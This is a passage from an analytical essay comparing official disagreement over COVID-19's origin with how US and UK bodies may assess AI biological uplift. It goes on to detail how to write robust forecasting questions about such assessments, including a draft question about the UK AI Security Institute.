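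The novice trial gives some support to each side. About 19 in 20 participants with AI failed to finish the core sequence in eight weeks, which suggests that practical skill was a serious barrier for beginners using mid-2025 models. But they got further than participants without AI at almost every step, so written guidance seemed to help. A longer trial with current models could show whether that early progress leads to more completed work.

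Researchers can dispute this point in public, but US officials mostly cannot. The known arguments inside the administration are about who should test models and how strictly. Hindustan Times reports that some officials were upset with the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, for taking more control of the process. He also favours giving security more weight in evaluations. That could lead him and the testing centre to set different thresholds, but there is no public evidence that they have reached different findings on a model.

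A split between the US and UK bodies would be easier to detect if both published results on the same model. They have agreed to share research and testing, so they may already have compared such results in private. Since June 2026, only the British results have been available to the public.

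## How far does the COVID-19 case carry over to AI uplift?

The COVID-19 case is a better guide to how official bodies will behave when they judge AI uplift than to how much evidence they will have. Investigators cannot repeat the events of autumn 2019, but testers can check an earlier uplift result by giving the same AI model to a new group of novices. This advantage is limited because developers replace their models quickly and testers cannot let volunteers attempt a real attack.

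### The case for the comparison

As with the virus, agencies with different jobs may have to answer the same question. The US testing centre is industry's main government contact for testing commercial models, according to NIST (2025). The National Security Agency (NSA) deals with foreign spies and hackers. The FBI belongs to a Justice Department group set up to coordinate cases involving AI, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Staff who work with AI companies every day and staff who investigate attacks may start with different views of what is likely, and if the evidence is weak, they will still disagree.

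A developer can lose customers if officials decide that its model is dangerous. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. Officials who decide that a model is safe may have to answer for a later attack. People who face such consequences tend to hedge, and developers already use phrases such as "cannot rule out". The leaders of the US bodies also answer to politicians, who can replace them.

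The comparison would be closest if investigators found that someone who released a pathogen had consulted an AI model. They would have to judge, from incomplete records of a single event, whether the attacker would have failed without the model. The FBI and the testing centre could disagree about that for years. A trial with novices would help only a little, because it measures the average effect on its participants rather than the effect on one attacker.

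### The case against it

Most questions about uplift are about what a model can do for a type of user, which testers can study directly. They can randomly assign who gets the model, so that the groups with and without it are otherwise similar, and they can keep a copy of the model to repeat the test later. If two bodies disagree, they can design an experiment whose result would favour one of them. The intelligence agencies knew what evidence would distinguish their two hypotheses, but they could not produce it themselves, and most of it would have had to come from China.

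Repeated trials can bring people who start far apart closer to agreement. In an invented example, one body begins with odds of 4 to 1 against a model giving substantial uplift, and another with even odds. They run five independent trials, and each result is twice as probable if the uplift is substantial as if it is not. Because the strengths of independent evidence multiply, the trials together favour substantial uplift by 32 to 1. The sceptical body moves from 20 to 89 percent and the other from 50 to 97 percent. Rereading the same intelligence reports could not have brought the agencies together in this way.

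Five trials with the same flaw are less useful. If every team replaces a dangerous task with a much easier harmless one, all five will overestimate what novices can do, and their agreement will make the overestimate look more credible.

AI developers have also been more helpful than China's government, but their cooperation is voluntary. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit the access of the independent firms that evaluate them, or stop using those firms. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI rely entirely on evaluations by companies or by assessors they choose. That overlooks government testers, though they too need the companies' permission to see a model before release.

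### Trials are slower than releases

The novice trial by Hong and colleagues left a wide range for AI's effect, from 0.74 to 2.62 times the chance of success. Halving that uncertainty would take about four times as many people, 612 instead of 153. If the average effect stayed the same, the range would shrink to roughly 1.0 to 1.9. Researchers could then say that AI probably had not doubled novices' success, but they could barely rule out that it had no effect.

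They would also be describing old models. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, while the June 2026 executive order asks for up to 30 days of early access. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reports that the period had been 90 days, which would have been long enough for an eight-week trial. The order concerns cyber capabilities, but 30 days would also be too short for officials who wanted the result of such a biology trial before a release. Developers also release models without waiting for each other. In about three weeks of April 2026, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek each released models that anyone could download.

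Evidence that a model is dangerous tends to stay valid longer than evidence that it is safe. If a 2025 model gave novices a lot of help, a more capable successor with the same safeguards probably would too, but if it gave them little help, its successor might still give them a lot. Evidence of danger can still go out of date when the alternatives improve, because a new model adds less for an attacker who can already download a good one.

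Even a quick trial would leave out the most dangerous steps. Suppose an attack has three stages, and AI doubles a novice's chance of completing each of the first two from 20 to 40 percent. Testers can measure that increase with harmless substitutes, but they cannot safely test the third stage. Suppose also that AI makes no difference to the third stage, and that two authorities disagree about how hard it is.

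| Assumed chance of completing the third stage | Whole attack without AI | Whole attack with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.12 percentage points |
| 50% | 2% | 8% | 6 percentage points |

Both bodies agree that AI makes the attack four times as likely to succeed, but their estimates of the added danger differ by a factor of 50. More trials of the first two stages would not resolve this difference. On this part of the question, they are in much the same position as the intelligence agencies, because their answers depend on an assumption that nobody can check.

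### How much help is "substantial"?

Two bodies can also agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether uplift is substantial. The table uses the novice trial's published range to estimate roughly how probable different effects are, assuming the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The last column gives the Directive 203 term for each probability.

| Definition of "substantial" uplift | Approximate probability | Directive 203 term |
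|---|---|---|
| Any increase in the chance of success | 85% | Very likely |
| At least 1.25 times the chance | 63% | Likely |
| At least 1.5 times the chance | 41% | Unlikely |
| At least twice the chance | 13% | Very unlikely |

A body could thus report that substantial uplift was very likely, very unlikely or anything in between, without misreading the trial. The right definition of "substantial" depends partly on values. An official worried about pandemics may care about a 25 percent increase, while one worried about slowing medical research may want to see a doubling before restricting a model. More data would make each probability more precise, but officials would still have to choose which row to use.

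### Why an AI finding might change

An agency that changes its answer about COVID-19's origin is reassessing the same event, whereas an AI body may change its answer because it is assessing a different model. The UK institute reported a much higher rate of simulated attacks for GPT-6 Astra than for an earlier OpenAI model. The earlier figure did not need correcting, and a headline saying that the institute now saw more danger would have been accurate.

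Officials can change whether the executive order covers a model without testing the model again. Suppose the order covers models whose cyber scores reach a secret threshold, and officials raise that threshold from 60 to 80. A model that had scored 70 would no longer be covered, although its abilities would be the same. Outsiders might learn only that the model was no longer covered.

New evidence is the most likely reason OpenAI changed its cyber rating of Astra from "cannot rule out" to "Critical". If the company changed neither the model nor its definition of "Critical" in between, further testing or analysis must have led it to the new rating.

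No public evidence shows that pressure has changed an official finding about AI uplift, so this example is hypothetical. Testers might write that a model "gives novices meaningful help with a biological attack". After a call from a senior official, their director might change this to "the evidence is inconclusive", even though the model, the threshold and the data had not changed. Pressure could equally change a finding from "inconclusive" to "meaningful help".

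These causes can overlap. A developer might release a model in the same month that the testing centre gets a new director and a new definition of uplift. Reversals may therefore be more common on AI than on COVID-19, and outsiders will learn less from each one about whether anybody interfered.

### Changes at the US testing centre

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he kept its focus on the subjects that matter most for uplift. He told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). CIO Dive reported that he also said "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", which sounds like a warning to testers not to find too much danger. MacKenzie,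 in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

Lutnick also told the centre to look for malign foreign influence through rivals' AI systems. An instruction like that can mislead the public even if every test is accurate. If a centre published its results on Chinese models but kept its results on American ones secret, the danger would seem to come mainly from Chinese models.

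The centre's leadership has changed more than the subjects it works on. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that this happened after officials realised he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Fall's departure is weaker evidence of political trouble, because a Commerce Department official described his appointment as temporary from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of the centre's parent agency has been acting director since then.

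The White House has reduced the centre's public role too. Besides stopping its model reports, officials told it to remove an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, Hindustan Times reports. A national security memo from the same period named security officials in its section on AI threats, but not the centre. According to La Nación, critics fear the centre may alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry because its staff report informally to the White House, while others think being closer to the President could bring it more attention and money.

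These changes all concern who runs the centre, what it studies and what it may publish, and none of them is evidence that it changed a finding. Showing that would require two versions of an evaluation of the same model, or a credible account from someone who had seen both. James Erdman claimed to have that kind of evidence about the CIA's work on COVID-19, but nobody has publicly made a similar claim about the testing centre. Because the centre's reports are secret, the absence of such a claim offers little reassurance that its findings weren't changed.

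A close relationship with political leaders is not by itself evidence of interference. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, as Transformer notes. The institute still publishes results, so outsiders can compare them with developers' claims.

### The intelligence director's new job

The two subjects now have an official in common, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced that Clayton would lead a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force, with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. In the announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), Trump wrote that the group would report to him and his chief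 of staff. He told it to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, and did not mention testing models.

Clayton also oversees the National Intelligence Council, which drafted the joint assessments of COVID-19. If the Council were to assess AI uplift, its analysts would work for an official whose other job is to keep American AI in the lead. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in September he rejected calls to pause AI development, because other countries would carry on. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes him as saying that "the risk of not being first is high".

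These are opinions about policy, and they do not commit Clayton to a view on uplift. Somebody can believe that AI models would help terrorists and still think a pause would be worse. Tulsi Gabbard's office, by contrast, had publicly endorsed one answer to the COVID-19 question its analysts were judging. Analysts might still guess which finding would be more convenient for Clayton.

The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around the start of February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement. It may show whether the director's office will take a public position on uplift. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that Clayton's appointment shows the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. If he is right, the Force could reach a conclusion without publishing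 its evidence.

### Pressure to exaggerate

Political pressure could also make AI look more dangerous. Security agencies have a reason to stress danger when they want more control over testing, and some administration officials already think the June order gave a new group work that the centre was doing. A developer can benefit from a high danger rating because it advertises how capable the model is. Officials who want to restrict Chinese models would benefit from evidence that those models provide uplift.

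The Commerce Department imposed the restrictions on Anthropic after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon, according to a UPI report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* An official who wanted to pressure Anthropic would have welcomed a test result that made its models look dangerous, though there is no evidence that anyone asked for one.

By contrast, David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models and hinder innovation. Testers listening to both him and the security officials would have heard opposite complaints about their work.

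The balance may shift in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have promised to investigate AI companies. The new majority could gain from evidence that the administration had allowed dangerous models onto the market, and the administration from evidence that it had not. Congress could also force the release of secret test results, which would help outsiders judge whether either side had influenced them.

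### Which features carry over

| Feature | COVID-19's origin | AI uplift | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies with different missions | Eight agencies and the National Intelligence Council | The US testing centre, the NSA, the UK institute and perhaps the FBI | Yes |
| Findings with policy costs | Relations with China and research funding | Export restrictions and delayed releases | Yes |
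| Hedged wording | "Most likely", with low confidence | "Cannot rule out" | Yes |
| Leaders who answer to politicians | Agency heads and the Director of National Intelligence | The same director, and the heads of the testing bodies | Yes |
| Secret evidence | Much of the intelligence reporting | Classified thresholds and unpublished tests, alongside public trials | Partly |
| Evidence held by an interested party | China's government, which obstructed investigators | Developers, which cooperate voluntarily | Partly |
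| A step that nobody can test | How the first infection happened | The most dangerous stages of an attack | Partly |
| A single past event | Yes | Only after a real attack | Mostly no |
| No way to repeat the test | Yes | Testers can repeat trials if they keep a copy of the model | No |
| A subject that stays the same | Yes | Models, safeguards and users all change | No |
| A published count of official positions | Yes | None in the United States | No |

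## How should an AI uplift question be written if its authorities may split?

Anyone writing a forecasting question about AI uplift must first decide whether it is about the uplift itself or about what an official body will say. The two can have very different probabilities. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70 percent chance that a model gives novices real uplift. The body named in the question has a 50 percent chance of publishing an assessment in time, whatever the truth. If it publishes, it has a 40 percent chance of saying yes when the uplift is real, because officials hedge, and a 5 percent chance of saying yes when it isn't. The chance that the question resolves yes is

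0.5 × (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.05) = 0.1475

or about 15 percent.

These invented numbers show how badly a reader could err by treating the 15 percent as a forecast of danger. The forecast would rise only to 18 percent if the forecaster became 90 percent sure that the uplift was real, but to 27 percent if the body instead became 90 percent likely to publish. A yes would also be stronger evidence than a no. It would raise the probability of real uplift from 70 to 95 percent, while a no would lower it only to 66 percent, since the body may have published nothing.

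Metaculus discourages questions that depend on a person or group saying particular words. One of the two examples of poor questions in its *Question Approval Checklist* is the site's own 2021 question about a laboratory in Hubei. Metaculus reasons that people under great pressure to make a statement often choose vague or softened words, and even broad criteria then lead to arguments. It makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms.

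An uplift question will usually need that exception, because somebody has to run a study and report the result. The author also has to state the question's subject explicitly, because Metaculus assumes that a question naming a source is about the true answer unless the author specifically stresses otherwise.

### Whose statement, and about what?

An AI uplift question should name the body and the kind of document that will decide its answer. Metaculus' *Health agencies claim COVID lab origin* (2020) required at least two public health agencies to claim that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. The answer in January 2025 was no. The FBI and the Energy Department had both taken that position by then, but they didn't count because neither is a public health agency.

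Choosing the document is harder for an AI question, because some of the UK AI Security Institute's findings appear only in developers' system cards. Accepting only the institute's own reports means missing them, but accepting system cards gives the developer some control over the result.

The question should also specify a model, a user group and a comparison. According to *AI and biological risk*, a LessWrong post about capability thresholds, OpenAI's "High" level and Anthropic's equivalent both concern substantial help for novices, such as people with an undergraduate background in science or engineering. A Manifold question, *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation*, is about people with a high-school education. A model might help a biology graduate a great deal but give too little help to someone with a high-school education, so questions about the two groups could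 have different correct answers.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* prohibit hazardous information in questions, so an author should specify the task by describing harmless practice tasks and leave out the steps of an attack. The author should also check that the answer isn't already yes. Metaculus had to resolve a question about a new Facebook feature as ambiguous because Facebook had introduced the feature before the question opened.

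### What counts as yes?

Anthropic's testers found that, for novices, its model Claude Opus 4 "substantially increased risk in certain parts" of the process of acquiring a biological weapon. *AI and biological risk* says it is unclear whether Anthropic considered this close to its threshold. If a question required "substantial uplift", one side would quote "substantially" to argue that the requirement had been met, while the other would quote "certain parts" to argue that it had not.

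An author can prevent some of these arguments by listing accepted phrases, such as "judges it likely", and rejected ones, such as "may", "could" and "cannot rule out". "Significant" needs a definition, because a study can find a statistically significant effect that is too small to matter. A numerical threshold is clearer if the body publishes numbers. The organiser can accept a judgment at any confidence level and report the level if the body gives one, since it may leave it out, as ODNI did in 2023.

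Dissent is fairly easy to handle, because the rule can count a report's main finding even if some of the experts disagreed with it. Requiring unanimity would let one person block a yes.

Abstention needs more care, because a body that writes "we could not determine whether the model helps" has given an answer, unlike one that publishes nothing. In Polymarket's disputes, people who decline to choose can lose even when they are the larger group. Holders of a cryptocurrency vote on the outcome, and an answer needs 65 percent of the vote. According to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of past rulings, if 60 percent vote that it is too early to decide and 40 percent vote yes, the next round will probably shift to yes.

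### Which date counts?

A rule can require the body to reach its judgment by the deadline or to publish it by then. Polymarket has used both approaches. In one market, a large earthquake had to happen before August 2025, but the official record could appear up to a week later. In its markets on executive orders, the order must appear in the Federal Register by noon the next day, or the answer is no even if the president signed it.

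The publication date is safer for an uplift question because outsiders can check it, but an official who wants the question to resolve no can hold the report back until the deadline has passed.

If a leaked assessment can settle the question, traders have a reason to obtain or forge one. That is especially undesirable for secret work on biological or cyber attacks, and Metaculus tries to avoid questions that reward harmful acts. If leaks don't count, the question may resolve no even though newspapers have widely reported a yes, but a question writer can reasonably accept that embarrassment.

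### What if the source changes its answer?

Kalshi, a US prediction market, took bets on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars, to be settled when a major news source published the number. According to *Mantic Monday*, a column on Astral Codex Ten, the New York Times published a figure within minutes, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi kept the first figure, so people who had correctly predicted the second lost their bets.

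A more serious dispute concerned a November 2025 Polymarket market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. The deciding source was a map by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that someone edited the map to show a Russian advance at about the time the market resolved. Polymarket paid the winners, and the edit was gone by the next morning, according to Responsible Statecraft.

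In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War apologised for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" but did not mention gambling. The think tank now puts a note on the map while staff are making changes and another when the day's version is final. *Mantic Monday* reports that it also fired a member of staff.

A lot of money depended on that one source. CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk* cites a count of about 97 active bets on the war that month, with nearly $96.8 million in volume. Polymarket's voters are supposed to disregard a source they suspect somebody has manipulated, but that doesn't help if they become suspicious only after the payout. A two-day waiting period would have exposed the false edit.

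An uplift question needs a waiting period too, but a longer one, because a research report takes longer to check than a map. The rule should also specify how to treat later reversals. It could fix the result when the period ends, or it could use the body's position on the final day, which allows honest corrections but gives a new director until then to change the answer. Metaculus can re-resolve a question if the original ruling was wrong given the information available at the time, but a body changing its position a year later does not meet that condition.

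### What if the body disappears?

A new name is the easiest change to deal with. When MicroStrategy renamed itself Strategy, Polymarket's voters treated it as the same company. The US testing centre has already changed its name, so a question about it should cover any office that takes over its model testing. A merger is harder to deal with, because the new office may have different staff and a different purpose.

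A change to an authority's categories can disrupt a forecasting question as much as a change to its name. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would report a system with a "High" risk score for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats by the end of 2025. In April OpenAI replaced the framework behind that score. The organisers wrote in *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* that the question would resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI now tracked those threats differently.

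The question later resolved as yes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which the organisers helped to write, reports that result and says that a later model, GPT-5.2, seemed to have met the old definition. Metaculus' copy of the question, *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*, shows a 10 percent forecast and no resolution. The organisers could have defended either ruling. They would have avoided the problem by specifying in the original text whether a new framework would end the question or they would apply the old definition themselves.

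A fallback source helps only if it can resolve the same question. The rules of Polymarket Explorer's *Will Russia enter Myrne by...?* name a second map in case the first becomes unavailable, then credible news reports. Both maps cover the same territory. If the UK institute closed, however, the US centre might be testing a different model against a different threshold, and switching to it would then change what people had been forecasting.

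Metaculus might make that substitution anyway. If its staff judge a source "defunct, obsolete, or inadequate", they try to find a functional equivalent unless the question's text forbids it. "Inadequate" could cover a body whose new leaders had discredited it, and people would disagree about when that had happened. A question writer who wants to ask specifically about one body's statements should therefore rule out substitutes in the text.

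The last resort is to close the question without an answer. Since April 2023, Metaculus has labeled such questions "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question does not fit them. Before then, "Ambiguous" covered both cases, so the label on the 2021 Hubei question could mean either.

Nobody receives a score in either case, so annulment wastes everyone's work. In the opening example, this would happen half the time if the question were annulled whenever the body published nothing. But the forecast would be 30 percent instead of 15, because it would no longer depend on whether the body published.

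### One body or several?

An author who expects official bodies to disagree can combine their answers in several ways.

| Design | Gain | Cost | Route to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authority | Few arguments about the result | One mistake or one silence decides everything | Pressure on one director |
| Majority of named bodies | A single mistaken body cannot produce a yes | Undecided bodies can prevent a yes | Persuading a few bodies to abstain |
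| Any one of several | Catches a warning that other bodies miss | More false alarms as the list grows | Pressure on whichever body is easiest to influence |
| Panel appointed in advance | Can handle cases the author did not foresee | Slow, and forecasters must predict the panel | Choosing or lobbying its members |
| A separate question for each body | Keeps disagreement visible | Fewer forecasters for each question | Publicising only the convenient result |
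| Fractional resolution | Records a split as a split | The fraction is easy to mistake for a probability | Adding or removing bodies |

The opening numbers show how much the first three designs differ. Suppose three bodies all publish, each has the same 40 percent and 5 percent chances of saying yes, and their answers are independent given the truth.

| Rule | Chance of yes | Chance uplift is real after a yes | Chance uplift is real after a no |
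|---|---|---|---|
| One named body says yes | 30% | 95% | 60% |
| At least one of the three says yes | 59% | 93% | 37% |
| At least two of the three say yes | 25% | 99% | 60% |

The any-one rule is twice as likely as the single-body rule to produce a yes, even though the three bodies are equally cautious. A no under the any-one rule is also the most informative, because all three bodies had a chance to raise the alarm. The majority rule gives the most trustworthy yes. These advantages shrink if the bodies share evidence and advisers, as the agencies did on COVID-19. If the bodies always gave the same answer, all three rules would behave like the single-body rule.

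A panel is most useful when the words in a rule turn out to be vague. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between two people on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100 by the end of 2021. Near the deadline, it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or as a restaurant, and they ended up using an arbiter. If the two sides appoint an arbiter at the start, neither knows yet which candidate would help it. A discussion under *Systematizing Epistemics* treats this as a trade-off between writing details at the start and agreeing on principles and a procedure for settling them later.

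Metaculus has a version of this, called a Resolution Council, for its most important questions. The question names one or more people who will decide the result, and Metaculus may replace anyone who becomes unavailable.

An open vote is easier to capture than a named panel. *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal. Traders who had bet on yes waited until the company's employees were out of the office and few people were voting, then pushed for a yes vote. An employee objected with two minutes left, too late for voters to change course, and then switched to yes. The final vote was 99 percent yes, although the apparent agreement had collapsed.

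The Manifold post *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends fractional resolution when an event only partly happened, for example settling the market at 75 percent yes instead of cancelling it. If one of three bodies found uplift, the organiser could settle an uplift question at 33 percent yes.

That number would describe the bodies, which people easily forget. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of its panel would later say that AI progress matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, and the institute first presented it as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. It changed its report after a critic objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

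Writing a separate question for each body works best when the disagreement itself matters, as it does here. Readers can see what each body said, and the organiser does not have to decide whose answer represents the government.

### A model question

The draft question below is about the UK AI Security Institute because it still publishes results. An organiser could ask the same question about the US centre by changing the name.

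*Will the UK AI Security Institute report in 2027 that an AI model substantially helps novices with practical biology?*

1. The institute must publish the report itself between 1 January and 31 December 2027. Leaks, interviews and developers' system cards do not count.
2. The report must cover a general-purpose AI model that its developer first released on or after 1 July 2026. The institute may test it with or without its usual safeguards.
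3. The study must randomly assign novices to use the model or to work with the internet but no AI model. Novices have at most an undergraduate science degree and no paid laboratory experience. Both groups must do practical laboratory tasks, which can be harmless substitutes for dangerous ones.
4. The answer is yes if the report's best estimate is that the model makes success at least 1.5 times as likely, on the main outcome the researchers chose before the study. If there is no such estimate, the main conclusion must be that the model "probably" or "likely" gives "substantial" help, or something stronger. "May", "could" and "cannot rule out" do not count. Any confidence level is enough, and dissents do not change the result.
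5. If the institute publishes one or more reports that meet the first three conditions but none that meets the fourth, the answer is no. This includes a report that the institute could not reach a conclusion.
6. The organiser uses the text as it stands 30 days after publication and announces the result on 31 January 2028. Later revisions and retractions do not count, unless the institute announces before that date that it never authorised the report.
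7. If the government renames the institute or moves its model testing elsewhere, the office that takes over the testing becomes the authority. No other body can replace it.
8. If no report meets the first three conditions, the organiser annuls the question.

A companion question covers whether the institute will publish a report that meets the first three conditions. With the invented numbers, forecasters would put the companion question at 50 percent and the main question at 30 percent. Multiplying the two gives the original 15 percent, but readers can now see how much of the doubt is about publication.

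Earlier findings help check the question's wording. If the institute had run Hong and colleagues' novice trial on a recent enough model, the answer would have been no, because neither the planned comparison nor the later estimate of 1.4 reached the threshold. The institute's own finding about written plans would not have qualified, because writing a plan is not laboratory work.

### Five difficult cases

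A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* notes that traders can ask whoever resolves a market how they would rule in a hypothetical case. An organiser could publish the answers to the five cases below when the question opens, so nobody gains an advantage by asking privately.

Suppose that in May 2027 the UK institute reports that a model makes novices 1.8 times as likely to succeed, while the US centre reports 1.1 times for the same model. The British question would resolve yes and the American one no. If the institute's own scientists disagree, its question resolves according to the report's best estimate. If the institute publishes two rival estimates and endorses neither, the question resolves no.

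If the institute writes that a model "may give novices meaningful help at some stages" and gives no estimate, the question resolves no. A harder case is the same sentence accompanied by a best estimate of 1.6, with a range from 0.9 to 2.8. The question then resolves yes, even though the officials' wording is cautious and the study could not rule out that the model slightly hindered novices. A question writer who finds this too generous could require the bottom of the range to be above 1, but small trials would then nearly always lead to a no.

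If the institute publishes nothing, the organiser annuls the main question and the companion question resolves no. This works well if the decision to publish doesn't depend on the findings. But if officials publish reassuring results and withhold alarming ones, the forecast on the main question will be low no matter how dangerous the models are.

New leaders might reverse the institute's finding. For example, the institute might report a ratio of 1.7 in March, get a new director in August, and publish a new analysis of the same data in September with a ratio of 1.2. The answer would remain yes because the March report had stood for 30 days. If the two reports had appeared in the opposite order, the answer would have changed from no to yes. Under the draft, political pressure could therefore overturn a no more easily than a yes. A second companion question, on whether the institute's latest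 report as of 31 December supports a yes, would show whether the finding had survived.

If the institute retracts the report on day 20, the organiser ignores the report. A retraction on day 40 comes too late, and the yes stands unless the institute adds that an employee posted the report without permission. In that case, the exception in the sixth rule applies and the organiser ignores the report. That exception exists because of cases like the altered war map, but it also lets a new director erase an unwelcome finding by calling it unauthorised. An organiser could limit this abuse by asking for evidence that nobody approved the report at the time.

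### Does this measure paperwork or danger?

A forecaster could do well on the draft by studying the institute's budget and publication schedule, without learning any biology. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among the ways that technical questions miss the uncertainty their authors care about. Tighter wording reduces arguments about the result, but the question would still resolve on an official report rather than on an attacker's success.

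It would be better to ask about the official finding and the uplift separately than to loosen the wording. If the question were simply whether AI gives novices substantial uplift, somebody would still have to decide the answer, and forecasters would have to guess who and by what standard. The separate uplift question could be how likely it is that the best model available at the end of 2027 would make novices at least 1.5 times as successful in a large, well-run trial. The RAND Forecasting Initiative used an unscored question like this for COVID-19's origin. An advantage of the uplift question is that somebody might run the trial, which would let the organiser score the forecasts.

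Having both forecasts also helps readers interpret changes. If the official forecast fell from 15 to 8 percent while the direct forecast stayed at 70, the cause would probably be news about the institute, such as a budget cut. If both rose, the cause would more likely be news about the models.

The survey about OpenAI's risk levels lacked such a pair. Its median forecast of a "High" score was 30 percent, and Epoch AI had to infer why it was so low from respondents' written comments. It concluded that they had mainly underestimated how much the models would help people, and perhaps also overestimated OpenAI's incentive to report low scores. A direct question about that help would have measured the first mistake separately.

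When forecasts are made separately, one can also remain useful after another proves wrong. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts thought that certain AI capabilities would raise biological risk from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, but did not expect those capabilities until at least 2030. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, some of them already existed. Readers can discard the date and still use the estimate of how much the capabilities would raise the risk. They could not have told which part to keep if the two had been combined into a single forecast.

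The direct question is still the weaker of the two. It can't be scored unless somebody runs the trial, so forecasters have less reason to work hard on it. Reciprocal scoring would give them a reason, but it would reward predicting what other forecasters will say. An organiser who publishes both forecasts should therefore state which one will be scored against a real outcome.
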